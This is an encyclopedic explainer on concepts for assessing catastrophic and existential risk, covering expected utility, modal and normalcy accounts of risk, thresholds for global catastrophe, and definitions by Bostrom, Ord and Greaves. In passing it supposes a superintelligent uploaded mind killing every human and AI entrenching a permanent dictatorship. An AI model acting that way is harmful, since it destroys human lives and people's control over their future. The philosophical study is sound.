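# How to assess catastrophic and existential risks: concepts, tail events and the claims of future generations

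## What is a risk?

Assessing catastrophic and existential risks means estimating how bad and how likely worldwide harms would be, and judging how much effort to spend on preventing them. A global catastrophe does very great harm worldwide. An existential catastrophe ends humanity or permanently destroys most of the value its future could have had. The usual examples are nuclear war, asteroid impacts, climate change, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence. The field took most of its methods from economists and safety engineers, who developed them for harms that happen often enough to count, such as car crashes and pump failures. Human extinction has never happened, and most of the people it would affect are not yet born, so it is an open question how far those methods apply to these risks.

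The word "risk" itself causes trouble, because specialists use it for different things. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, lists five common technical meanings and illustrates them all with smoking:

- An unwanted event that may or may not happen. Lung cancer is one of the major risks that smokers face.
- The cause of such an event. Smoking is a health risk.
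- The probability of such an event. The risk that smoking will shorten a smoker's life is as high as 50%.
- The expected severity of such events, meaning their probability multiplied by a measure of how bad they would be. The total risk from smoking is higher than that from any other cause that risk analysts have studied.
- The fact that a decision-maker knows the probabilities. Researchers know the odds of the various diseases so well that the choice to smoke is a "decision under risk".

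According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), people have calculated expected severities since the 17th century but only recently began calling them "risk". This usage entered risk analysis with the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), an influential 1975 report on accidents at American nuclear power plants. Many disciplines now treat expected severity as the standard meaning of "risk", and some risk analysts accept no other.

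In ordinary speech, "risk" does not mean probability multiplied by severity. Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2020), in *Varieties of Risk*, give the example of an airline passenger who might die in a crash or might sit next to an irritating person. The crash plausibly has the higher product of probability and severity, yet it would be misleading to tell the passenger that there is a greater risk of crashing than of having an irritating neighbour. The product also hides whether the probability or the severity is large. Below, "risk" therefore means a possible bad outcome together with its probability, and "expected loss" means probability multiplied by severity.

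### Expected value and expected utility

Expected loss is a case of expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If an action has n possible outcomes with values v₁ to vₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ.

Suppose a chemical plant has a one in two chance of a leak that would kill two people, and a dam has a one in a million chance of a collapse that would kill a million. The expected loss is one death in both cases: ½ × 2 for the leak and 1/1,000,000 × 1,000,000 for the dam. A planner who looks only at expected deaths has no reason to fix one before the other.

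Expected utility replaces the raw quantity (deaths, dollars) with a measure of how much it matters, a utility function u:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

Someone with savings of $10,000 who can double or lose them on a coin toss has an expected value of $10,000 whether or not they take the bet. If the utility of money is its square root, keeping the savings is worth 100 units and the toss only about 71, so they should refuse. Weighting deaths in a similar way can distinguish the leak from the dam. If the badness of a disaster grew with the square of the death toll, the leak would have an expected badness of 2 and the dam an expected badness of a million. Whether badness grows faster than the size of a disaster is an ethical question, and the formula is compatible with any answer.

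The case for maximising expected utility rests largely on a theorem from the 1940s. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if people can compare any two gambles, and their preferences also satisfy the three conditions below, they act as if they were maximising the expected value of some utility function.

Under *transitivity*, anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A commuter who prefers the train to the bus and the bus to the car should prefer the train to the car. If she instead prefers the car to the train, she would pay a little to swap the car for the bus, the bus for the train, and the train for the car, and end up where she started with less money.

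*Continuity* is the condition that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Let A be $20, B be $10 and C be death. Continuity then requires some chance of death so small that a gamble with that chance of death, and $20 otherwise, is exactly as good as a safe $10. People take similar gambles when they cross busy roads to save ten dollars, though the requirement sounds shocking.

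*Independence* means that a preference between A and B survives when the same chance of some third outcome C is mixed into both. Someone who prefers tea to coffee should prefer "tea if heads, water if tails" to "coffee if heads, water if tails". The economist Maurice Allais found choices in which many people break this rule. Offered either $1 million for certain or a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing, they take the certain million. Offered either an 11% chance of $1 million or a 10% chance of $5 million, they take the second. The two problems differ only in an 89% share of the probability, which yields $1 million under both options in the first problem and nothing under both options in the second. Under independence, that share should not affect the choice. Philosophers still disagree about whether people who choose this way are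 making a mistake or showing a reasonable concern for certainty.

### Kinds of probability

Both formulas need probabilities, but "probability" can mean several things. Yang (2021), in *What's Wrong with Modal Conceptions of Luck and Risk*, distinguishes objective chance, which is a feature of the world whatever anyone believes, from credence, which is how strongly a person believes something, and from epistemic (or evidential) probability, which is how far the evidence supports it. Suppose a bent coin lands heads 70% of the time. The objective chance of heads is 0.7. An observer who knows that the coin is bent, but not which way, has evidence that supports heads to degree 0.5. A gambler with a lucky feeling may have a credence of 0.9 that the evidence does not justify.

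Long records of car crashes bring the evidential probability of a crash close to its objective chance. An unprecedented catastrophe has no such record, so a claim like "the chance of extinction this century is one in a thousand" makes most sense as a claim about evidence. Two people with different evidence can give different figures and both be right, and new evidence can change a figure overnight even if the danger stays the same.

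Decision theorists also separate risk from uncertainty. In their usage a decision is "under risk" when the probabilities are available and "under uncertainty" when they are missing or known only roughly. Hansson argues that the only clear cases of risk in this sense come from textbooks, with dice and coins that everyone takes to be fair. Outside textbooks, treating a choice as one under risk means simplifying the description of it. Even an exact figure from an expert leaves a non-expert with the possibility that the expert is wrong, and Hansson notes that this possibility may be the dominant part of the danger from a complex technology. (What to do when the probabilities are missing altogether is a separate problem, with its own decision rules.)

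### The value of a statistical life

Governments that compare safety measures need to weigh deaths against money. They usually use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. Suppose a city of 100,000 people can buy a water filter that lowers each resident's chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000, and each resident would pay $100 for it. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life in that city is $10 million, or $100 divided by 1/100,000.

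The name is misleading. The $10 million figure describes only how the city's residents trade money against very small changes in their own risk, and none of them has agreed to die for that sum. Multiplied by eight billion people, the figure comes to $80,000 trillion, several hundred times the world's annual economic output, so it cannot be what humanity would or could pay to avoid certain extinction.

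### Is risk a matter of probability at all?

In *Risk* (2015), Duncan Pritchard rejects the assumption made so far that the more probable of two equally bad outcomes is the greater risk. On his modal account, risk depends on how easily the bad event could happen. He explains this using possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been. The more similar the actual world is to the closest possible world in which the event happens, the higher the risk.

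Pritchard's main case is a pair of hidden bombs. One will explode if six particular numbers between 1 and 49 come up in the national lottery, at odds of fourteen million to one. The other will explode only if the weakest horse in the Grand National wins by at least ten furlongs, the worst football team left in the FA Cup beats the best by at least ten goals, and the Queen spontaneously speaks a sentence of Polish in her next public speech. Pritchard stipulates the same odds for these three events together. On a probabilistic account, the two bombs are equally risky. Pritchard judges the lottery bomb far riskier because it would explode if a few coloured balls fell differently, while the world would have to be very different for the other bomb to explode.

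Ebert and colleagues doubt that the example shows so much. A bookmaker quoted them odds of 5,000 to 1 on such a ten-goal win. Three independent events at those odds would have a combined probability of about 1 in 125 billion, so readers who find the second bomb safer may simply not believe the stipulated probability. They also asked 105 people about the two cases. Most preferred to face the second bomb, but most also judged the risk of an explosion to be equal, and only about a third called the lottery bomb riskier.

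Critics mainly object that the modal account cannot guide action. It measures risk by similarity to the actual world, and no world is more similar to the actual world than itself, so whatever is true is automatically at maximum risk of being true. Someone about to drill into the wall of a 1970s house wants to know the risk that it contains asbestos. If it does, the modal risk is as high as possible, so a low modal risk means there is no asbestos. Pritchard has replied that a person can still reasonably judge the risk to be low on limited information. Martin Smith answered in *An objection to the modal account of risk* (2023) that this does not help, because anyone in a position to judge the modal risk low must already be in a position to judge that the wall is free of asbestos, and then no longer needs the notion of risk. The objection seems decisive against the modal account as a guide to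 decisions, since people need to weigh low risks of things that may turn out to be true.

Ebert and colleagues propose a replacement that ranks worlds by how normal they are. An event is abnormal if it would call for a special explanation. A car's failure to start calls for one, such as a dead battery, but the drawing of a particular set of lottery numbers does not, however unlikely it is. On this normalcy account, which they call "normic", an event's risk depends on the most normal world in which it happens, and the more normal that world is, the higher the risk. Many abnormal events happen in the actual world, so an event that actually happens need not have had the maximum risk, and the asbestos problem no longer arises.

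Smith (2026) gives the best case for the normalcy account in *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk*. A huge pile of revolvers contains a single bullet. A man draws a revolver at random, spins the cylinder, aims at a stranger's head and pulls the trigger. If the pile is large enough, the stranger is no more likely to die than on an ordinary car journey, yet almost everyone finds the act monstrous. On the normalcy account the risk is high, because it would be no less normal for the bullet to be in that chamber than in any other. Someone who measures risk by probability can answer that the act is monstrous because the man, unlike a driver, endangers someone for no reason. The case is stronger evidence about blame than about how much danger the stranger was in.

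Lotteries are a problem for the normalcy account too. Ebert and colleagues describe a third bomb, which explodes if six particular numbers between 1 and 99 come up, at odds of about a billion to one. It is less dangerous than the fourteen-million-to-one bomb, but both results are equally normal. They conclude that normalcy cannot do everything a notion of risk must do, and they favour keeping it alongside probability. Hirvelä and Paterson (2024), in *A unified theory of risk*, argue that risks can also add up. A bet that loses if a die lands on five or six is riskier than one that loses only on six, but on the modal and normalcy accounts, the risk that either of two events happens is never greater than the larger of their separate risks. This matters for catastrophes. Ten independent threats with a 1% probability each give a probability of about 9.6% that at least one will strike. But if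 each would call for a special explanation, the normalcy account rates the risk of at least one striking no higher than the risk of the most normal threat.

Smith has since extended the scale, so that an event whose *failure* to happen would need explaining counts as riskier than one that could normally go either way. For example, the risk of rain is higher after one has heard drops on the window and seen a soaked umbrella in the hall than it was on waking. But rolling a one is still equally risky on a six-sided die and a twelve-sided die, and Smith accepts that normic risks do not add up as probabilities do. Hirvelä and Paterson instead combine the theories. They weight every possible world by its similarity to the actual one, and define the risk of an event as the total weight of the worlds in which it happens. Smith objects that this measure behaves so much like a probability that it may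 have the same problems as the probabilistic account.

Another question is what "similar" means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is far from clear how to define or determine the distance between possible worlds. Philosophers often interpret "if" sentences by appeal to the most similar worlds, and Alan Hájek, in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* (2025), finds structural problems with both "most" and "similar". He proposes using conditional chances instead, which brings probability back in. Yang reaches much the same conclusion about luck. Winning a lottery by matching six numbers out of 49 takes more luck than winning by matching one. A win is a nearby possibility in both cases, so a modal theorist has to say in what share of nearby worlds it occurs, and Yang sees no way to judge that without relying on the probability.

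For the largest catastrophes, the vagueness affects whether the modal account classes a risk as high or low. *Uncertainty, Change, and Three Accounts of Risk* argues that a radical transformation of the world is by definition distant from the actual world, so the modal account must class it as a low risk. People who worry about AI would hardly accept that an existential catastrophe is a low risk because it would change the world so much. A modal theorist could reply that only the change needed to set off the event should count, not the state of the world afterwards. On that view, a nuclear war that might follow a false alarm in a missile warning system is close to the actual world, because a false alarm is a small change. The same war is very distant if its aftermath counts.

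## When does a harm count as a catastrophe?

People do not call every large loss of life a catastrophe. The philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson (2020), in *Catastrophic Risk*, compares two ways of dying in Austria. When 155 people died in a train accident at Kaprun, the country held two days of national mourning and the regional governor spoke of a "catastrophe". In 2010, 552 people died on Austrian roads, and few people would call that a catastrophe, since the yearly toll had been falling. (Stefánsson dates the Kaprun accident to 2010 too. It happened in November 2000, when the yearly road toll was higher still, so the contrast stands.)

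The economist Richard Zeckhauser writes in *Economics of Catastrophes* that catastrophes are distinctive because they "come as a big bundle". Thousands of people die every day and thousands lose their jobs, but nobody counts this as a social catastrophe.

### Three definitions

The philosopher Martin Peterson (2002), in *The Limits of Catastrophe Aversion*, defines a catastrophe by how bad it is. In the simplest version, an outcome o is a catastrophe for an agent i if and only if

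uᵢ(o) ≤ n,

where uᵢ measures how desirable the agent finds each outcome and n is a fixed threshold. The agent can be a whole society. Some economists use a similar test, on which a catastrophe is an event that pushes consumption below a set level.

With a suitable n, the Kaprun accident is a catastrophe and a single road death is not, but 155 road deaths are harder to classify. Suppose the government raises the speed limit and 155 more people die over the next four months. It seems natural to treat these deaths as one outcome of one decision, which makes them a catastrophe. If the same deaths have no common cause, it is more natural to treat them as separate outcomes, none of them catastrophic. The definition therefore cannot settle the Austrian comparison until someone decides how to count outcomes.

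Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, compares risks instead of outcomes. Let (p, k) stand for a probability p of k deaths. In Stefánsson's formal statement,

(p, k) is more catastrophic than (p′, k′) if pk = p′k′ and k > k′.

If two risks have the same expected number of deaths, the one with fewer but larger accidents is more catastrophic. Suppose exactly one person dies on the roads each day, and each day there is a 1 in 155 chance of a train accident that kills 155 people. Both risks have an expected toll of one death a day, but the train risk is more catastrophic. Likewise, a one in a million chance of a million deaths is more catastrophic than one certain death.

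Keeney fixed the expected number of deaths to isolate people's attitude to large accidents. His definition therefore does not apply to the real Austrian figures, because roads kill far more people in expectation than ski trains do. It also does not identify which harms are catastrophes. Under it, an even chance of two deaths is more catastrophic than one certain death, though neither would be a catastrophe for a country. Deaths are also often only part of what makes a loss catastrophic, since some losses destabilise a society or an ecosystem and others of the same size do not. For this reason, Stefánsson thinks "fatality" must cover many kinds of loss, perhaps even all loss of welfare.

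A more serious problem is that the definition requires exact probabilities. If experts can only place the probability of a disaster between 0.1% and 1%, its expected toll varies tenfold, and nobody can say whether it equals that of something else. Stefánsson points out that the definition therefore excludes advanced AI and geo-engineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate), which are among the risks people most often call catastrophic.

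In 2004 the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner proposed a definition that needs no probabilities. For him a catastrophe does harm on such a scale, and so abruptly, that it seems "discontinuous with the flow of events" before it. This definition fits the Austrian case best, because the Kaprun accident interrupted ordinary life, while road deaths are part of it. But it excludes slow disasters such as HIV, which has killed more than 40 million people over four decades without striking at any one moment. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, lists the four risks in Posner's book as asteroid impacts, particle accelerator accidents, bioterrorism and climate change. Abrupt climate change would meet the definition, but gradual warming might do as much harm without meeting it. And if a ski train burned every month, the fires would become part of the normal flow of events, so Posner's definition would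 no longer count them as catastrophes.

### Catastrophes and expected utility

Someone who maximises expected utility gives no special treatment to outcomes below Peterson's threshold. Suppose a society regards any outcome worth −500 or less as a catastrophe. One policy has a 1% chance of an outcome worth −1,000 and otherwise changes nothing, so its expected utility is −10. Another policy is sure to bring a loss of 10. The maximiser is indifferent between them, although only the first can end in catastrophe. The maximiser also sees no extra value in removing a danger completely. Cutting the probability of the −1,000 outcome from 1% to zero is worth 10 units, the same as cutting it from 51% to 50%.

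Catastrophe aversion in Keeney's sense is different because a utility function can include it, for example by making badness grow with the square of the death toll. The extra weight grows smoothly with the number of deaths, so there is no point at which an accident becomes a catastrophe.

A society that maximises expected utility should also limit what it gives up to avert a catastrophe. Ayres and Sandilya (1986), in *Catastrophe avoidance and risk aversion*, calculated that the largest share of utility it should sacrifice shrinks in proportion to the catastrophe's probability. In the simplest case, a society has utility U, and a catastrophe with probability p would reduce this to zero. Doing nothing has an expected utility of (1 − p)U. Giving up a share s for complete protection leaves (1 − s)U, which is worth it only if s is no larger than p. If the probability is one in a thousand, the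 society should give up at most a thousandth of its utility.

Some theorists change expected utility theory to give rare events more weight. In *Catastrophical Risk*, Chichilnisky (2002) replaces von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms with a set that requires sensitivity to both rare and likely events. She proves that anyone who follows the new axioms ranks options by adding expected utility to a term that represents a desire to avoid catastrophe.

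Peterson set out several conditions that a catastrophe-averse decision rule should meet and proved that no rule can meet them all. According to Stefánsson, the principles that a catastrophe-averse rule violates are strictly weaker than those of expected utility theory, so rejecting expected utility does not remove the conflict. Peterson concluded that people should give up "rigid" catastrophe aversion, examples of which include maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. He then considered a less rigid kind.

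Peterson's related 2006 theorem makes the source of the trouble easier to see. It concerns a rule on which the option less likely to cause a catastrophe is always better, and options equally likely to cause one are equally good. Suppose two drugs each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The first has a 90% chance of curing a disease and a 9% chance of doing nothing, while the second has a 9% chance of curing it and a 90% chance of doing nothing. The rule ranks the drugs as equally good, but the first is plainly better. Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, proved that the conflict remains even when some probabilities and some values cannot be compared.

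If ordinary benefits only break ties between options with the same chance of catastrophe, then even the smallest increase in that chance outweighs any benefit, a conclusion hardly anyone accepts. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson 2018) examines two ways of allowing trade-offs and finds a drawback in each.

One option, ignoring small differences in the chance of catastrophe, can lead to circular preferences. Imagine a hundred policies, each slightly more dangerous and slightly more beneficial than the one before. If each increase in danger is too small to matter, each policy is better than the one before it. But the total increase in danger does matter, so the first policy is also better than the last.

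De minimis rules ignore any chance of catastrophe below some threshold. A regulator following such a rule could approve a hundred chemicals one at a time because the risk from each is below the threshold, even though their combined risk is well above it. To avoid this, the regulator would have to assess together everything it will ever consider, which is impossible in practice.

These theorems constrain only people who accept their conditions. A defender of special caution might tolerate the regulator's problem, since any real agency makes some decisions piecemeal. Circular preferences are harder to defend because they can lead someone to keep paying for swaps, as the commuter did with train, bus and car.

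### Catastrophe avoidance and fairness

Avoiding catastrophe can also conflict with equality. Stefánsson imagines a remote village with two doctors, Ann and Bob, that would struggle to replace them. Losing one doctor would be tragic, and losing both would be a catastrophe. The village must choose between options A and B in one case, and between options C and D in another.

| Option | Both die | Only Ann dies | Only Bob dies | Nobody dies | Expected deaths |
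|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| B | 50% | 0 | 0 | 50% | 1 |
| C | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1 |

Under A, one doctor dies and the other lives. Under B, either both die or both live, so anyone who cares about equal outcomes has a reason to choose B. But B has a 50% chance of leaving the village without a doctor, which cannot happen under A.

C puts only Ann at risk. D gives each doctor an independent 50% chance of dying, which seems fairer to Ann but has a 25% chance of killing both. In *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, Keeney and Winkler (1985) call equality in people's chances "ex ante" equity and equality in their outcomes "ex post" equity.

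Keeney had shown in 1980 that a preference for spreading risks conflicts with catastrophe aversion, and the village is small enough to check this by hand. Let u(k) be the utility of k deaths. Preferring D to C means that

¼u(2) + ½u(1) + ¼u(0) > u(1).

Subtracting ½u(1) from both sides and doubling gives

½u(2) + ½u(0) > u(1).

So anyone who prefers D to C must also prefer B, an even chance of two deaths or none, to A, one certain death. But a catastrophe-averse person prefers A to B.

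The argument assumes that only the number of deaths matters, and that the doctors' risks in D are independent. Without these assumptions, the doctors can have equal chances without the risk that both die. Option A also gives each doctor a 50% chance of dying, but it never kills both. If one of them has to do something fatal, they can draw lots. But if the expected toll is one death, they can have equal outcomes only if there is a 50% chance that both die.

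Hammerton and colleagues (1982), in a note also titled *Equity and Public Risk*, asked people about a larger version of the choice. Respondents judged whether the certain death of one unidentified person in a population of N is better or worse than an independent 1/N chance of death for everyone. In a large population, the second option has about a 37% chance of killing nobody and a 26% chance of killing two or more. A majority preferred the single certain death, which is the catastrophe-averse answer. But nobody knew who the victim would be, so respondents may have thought that everyone's chances were equal in both options. Their answers are therefore weak evidence that people would let a known individual like Ann carry all the danger.

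### Thresholds for a global catastrophe

For worldwide harms, most authors define a catastrophe by a rough minimum size. In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) use the title's term loosely for a risk that might seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. They include a disaster that causes 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses, even if some region escapes unharmed, but exclude one that causes 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage. They deliberately leave the range in between vague. Baum (2009), in a review of the book, simplifies this to a minimum of roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses.

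The numerical thresholds miss some harms that the definition includes. Bostrom and Cirkovic mention worldwide tyranny as a possible global catastrophe, and a tyranny could ruin billions of lives without killing 10 million people or shrinking the economy. The death toll is also a poor test of whether a disaster is global. Their list of past catastrophes includes the famine of China's Great Leap Forward, which killed tens of millions of people in one country. If a statistical life is valued at $10 million, as in the water filter example, the two thresholds also don't match, because 10 million deaths would be equivalent to $100 trillion, ten times the economic threshold.

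Peterson's counting problem also arises at this scale. Bostrom and Cirkovic note that one could add countless other events to their list, depending on how one divides and classifies misfortunes and chronic conditions. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide, so nine years of crashes together kill more than 10 million.

Other definitions use a share of the world's population. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Components of Global Catastrophic Risks* mentions a threshold of killing or seriously harming more than 10% of humanity, but cautions that a precise cut-off may not be possible or meaningful. Ten per cent is now about 800 million people, 80 times Bostrom and Cirkovic's figure. A share keeps its meaning as the population grows, but 10% is a very high threshold if only deaths count. HuffPost put the toll of the 1918 flu at up to one in twenty people, and those of the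 Black Death and the sixth-century Plague of Justinian nearer to one in six, so only the two plagues qualify by deaths alone. If serious harm also counts, whether the flu qualifies depends on how sick a survivor must have been.

The grant-maker Open Philanthropy considers both size and something like Posner's discontinuity. Its work on global catastrophes covers events that could kill a significant fraction of the world's population or cause disruption far outside historical experience. It does not specify what fraction counts as significant.

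American law sets no numerical threshold either. Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 as part of that December's defence act, and its definitions are now in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*. The Act defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), the bill as first introduced, had "harm, set back, or destroy". Removing "destroy" probably changes little, since anything that destroyed civilisation would also harm it. The Act defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction, which is narrower than the usual philosophical definition. It separately defines a "catastrophic incident" as a disaster that causes extraordinary casualties, damage or disruption in an area, so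 a severe hurricane could be a catastrophic incident without being a global catastrophe.

The lack of a numerical threshold matters because the Act requires expert estimates of the cumulative global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Homeland Security must report these estimates to Congress every ten years. The first assessment, by Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) at the research organisation RAND, repeats the Act's wording about harming or setting back civilisation. Two experts who agree about every danger could still give very different probabilities under that wording. The World Health Organization estimated that Covid-19 caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. An expert who used the 10-million threshold would count another such pandemic as a global catastrophe, while one who required the deaths of a tenth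 of humanity would count only a pandemic that killed more than 50 times as many people.

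## What makes a catastrophe existential?

Whether a catastrophe is existential depends on how much of humanity's future it destroys, which cannot be judged from the death toll alone. A pandemic that killed half of humanity would be a global catastrophe on any of the definitions above, but it would not be existential if the survivors rebuilt and their descendants flourished for a million years. A coup that killed nobody could be existential if it put the whole world under a tyranny that never ended. Philosophers have tried to define this loss of humanity's future in several ways.

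### From Bostrom to Ord

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in *Existential Risks* (2002). He sorted risks by scope, from personal to global, and by intensity, as endurable or terminal. Car theft is a personal, endurable risk, and genocide is a local, terminal one. An existential risk is both global and terminal: the bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A terminal outcome need not be fatal, since Bostrom counts a lifetime prison sentence as terminal for the prisoner. A Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years would be endurable for humanity, though terminal for many of its victims.

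Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, made two changes. Extinction now has to be "premature", and the potential at stake is potential for "desirable future development". He also divided existential risks into four classes, using the idea of technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest that is feasible:

- *Human extinction.* Humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
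- *Permanent stagnation.* Humanity survives but never reaches maturity. For example, a nuclear war destroys industrial civilisation, and the survivors cannot rebuild it because their ancestors have used up the easily mined coal and oil.
- *Flawed realisation.* Humanity reaches maturity but wastes most of what it could achieve. Machines without consciousness might replace people, leaving a wealthy world with nobody in it to enjoy the wealth.
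- *Subsequent ruination.* Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them, perhaps to hostile aliens.

Under Bostrom's definitions, permanent tyranny counts as stagnation if the regime blocks new technology, or as flawed realisation if it has advanced technology and uses it badly. A contented world that kept today's technology forever would also count as stagnation. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp call these definitions "techno-utopian".

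The philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, shortened the definition to "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". For him, losing this potential means getting locked into a bad set of futures, which could be of three kinds: a world without humans, a world that has permanently lost civilisation, or a dystopia that keeps civilisation in a terrible form. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes his explanation that a remote chance of recovery may remain, as long as most of the potential is gone. He deliberately leaves the threshold vague.

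Ord's wording does not mention technology, but it has similar consequences. He writes that if humanity's potential far exceeds its present state, then giving up further technological progress forever would be an existential catastrophe. He compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child, who does not suffer at the time but whose later life may be ruined.

### Why extinction is too narrow

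In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023; published in *The Monist* in 2024), the philosopher Hilary Greaves starts with the simplest definition, the extinction of the human species, and corrects it step by step. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down. If humanity lasted as long as physics allows, its end would not be a catastrophe in any sense that matters to decisions, so the definition has to be narrowed to premature extinction.

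Greaves also thinks the extinction of *Homo sapiens* is the wrong criterion. Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, imagines our species evolving over millions of years into a wiser, fitter and more altruistic one. *Homo sapiens* would be extinct, but nothing would have gone wrong. It also would not matter if these descendants had left Earth for other planets. Greaves therefore refers instead to "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

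The broader wording has its own drawback, because it does not always count the killing of all humans as an existential catastrophe. In another of Torres's cases, someone uploads the mind of a religious extremist to a computer. The mind copies and improves itself, and the resulting superintelligent beings kill every human and then live happily across the cosmos. Intelligent life from Earth has survived, so the definition is not met. Torres suggests asking instead whether the disaster strikes a population "that we care about", which gives the right answer for most readers but makes the definition depend on what they value.

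Even with the right unit, a definition based only on extinction leaves out too much. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe an inescapable totalitarian regime that controls the Earth for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone starves. If only extinction counts, the eruption is the existential catastrophe, even though humanity had lost nearly everything when the regime took over and something else would have killed everyone if the volcano had not. Greaves adds the case of extreme climate change that permanently shrinks the population the Earth can support but doesn't bring extinction any closer.

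To include such cases, Greaves defines an existential catastrophe as any event that is about as bad as premature extinction, or worse. This definition works only if premature extinction would be enormously bad, which some theories of population ethics deny.

### Actual value and expected value

"About as bad" could refer to what an event actually leads to. On that reading, an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves tests this with a case in which someone helps a stranger across the road. The small delay changes whom the stranger meets and which children are later born, and a century later someone who would not otherwise have existed sets up a permanent world tyranny. Helping the stranger led to an enormous loss, so it was an existential catastrophe under this definition.

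Greaves does not think this odd-sounding verdict refutes the definition. Nobody could have foreseen the result, and refusing to help might just as easily have led to a tyranny, so the verdict is no reason to stop helping pedestrians.

One way to avoid the odd verdict is to count only the harm contained in the event itself. This would count the deaths in a tsunami but not the tyranny that results from crossing the road. But most of what makes extinction so bad is the loss of all the centuries that would have followed, which is not part of the event either, so the restriction would exclude the cases that the term exists to describe. Another way is to count only losses that were reasonably predictable, but Greaves points out that this comes close to using expected value in the first place.

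Her definition by expected value compares two losses. Let E(V) be the expected value of the world on the evidence available, E_C(V) its expected value if event C happens, and E_X(V) its expected value if humanity goes extinct immediately but painlessly. Then C is an existential catastrophe if and only if

E(V) − E_C(V) > α × [E(V) − E_X(V)].

The left side is the expected value that C would destroy. The bracket on the right is the expected value of humanity's future, measured by how much immediate extinction would destroy. The extinction is painless so that the benchmark includes only the loss of that future. α is the "large fraction", which Greaves suggests could reasonably be 90% or 50%.

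Suppose that E(V) is 1,100 units and that immediate extinction would leave 100, the value of everything that has already happened. Humanity's future is then worth 1,000 units. A tyranny that lowered expected value to 300 would destroy 800 of them, or 80%, which is an existential catastrophe if α is 50% but not if α is 90%. The choice of α matters a great deal under a rule such as Bostrom's "maxipok", to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, because such a rule gives no weight to a loss just below the threshold.

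The formula also shows why the benchmark needs its assumption. If humanity's future were expected to be worse than immediate extinction, the right side would be negative. An event that changed nothing would then count as an existential catastrophe, because the left side would be zero and so greater than the right. Greaves accepts that people who do not think premature extinction is very bad would need another benchmark.

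### Secret Lock-in

The formula leaves open which probabilities to use and how to work out expected value "if C happens". Greaves explores both problems with a case she calls Secret Lock-in. A totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world and makes life grim for almost everyone. A resistance movement forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. In fact, powerful AI has made the regime permanent, but only the regime's inner core knows this. Intuitively, the takeover is the existential catastrophe, and people who later discover the truth only learn that it has already happened.

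Greaves starts with the evidential probabilities at one time and asks how supposing that an event happens would change them, rather than looking for the moment when they get worse. The probabilities might get much worse only when someone discovered the catastrophe, and might never do so if nobody discovered it. Looking for that moment would also miss extinction, which would leave nobody to hold the evidence.

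There are two ways to suppose that an event happens. *Conditioning* on the event means treating it as something we have learned and updating our other beliefs to fit. *Counterfactual imaging* means asking what would follow if the event happened, while leaving its causes as they were. Supposing that a barometer falls makes a storm more likely under conditioning, because barometers usually fall before storms, but not under imaging, because a falling barometer does not cause storms.

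Invented numbers illustrate the difference in Secret Lock-in. Suppose a permanent dictatorship is worth 0, the same as immediate extinction, and a future in which people overthrow it is worth 100. The public evidence gives a 10% probability that the regime is permanent, so the expected value is 90. Let D be the event that people find compelling evidence of permanence. There is a 4% probability that the regime is permanent and D happens, and a 1% probability that the regime is not permanent but D happens because the evidence is misleading.

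| Probabilities used | Regime permanent | Regime not permanent | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before D | 10% | 90% | 90 |
| Conditioned on D | 80% | 20% | 20 |
| Imaged on D | 10% | 90% | 90 |

Conditioning keeps only the 5% of cases in which D happens, and the regime is permanent in four-fifths of them. Expected value falls from 90 to 20, so with α at 50% the discovery is an existential catastrophe. Imaging moves each case without D to a similar case with D, without changing whether the regime is permanent or fragile. Most of the probability is then on cases in which the evidence is misleading. Expected value does not change, so the discovery is not an existential catastrophe.

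Greaves prefers imaging but notes that conditioning would do little practical harm. Counting the discovery as a catastrophe would not misdirect money, because nobody could make the bad news less likely without also making good news about the regime less likely.

Imaging also makes the verdict depend on how we describe the takeover. The takeover removes all the expected value in the example if we describe it as "a permanent dictatorship takes over", but much less if we leave out "permanent" and the evidence at the time suggests that such regimes usually fall.

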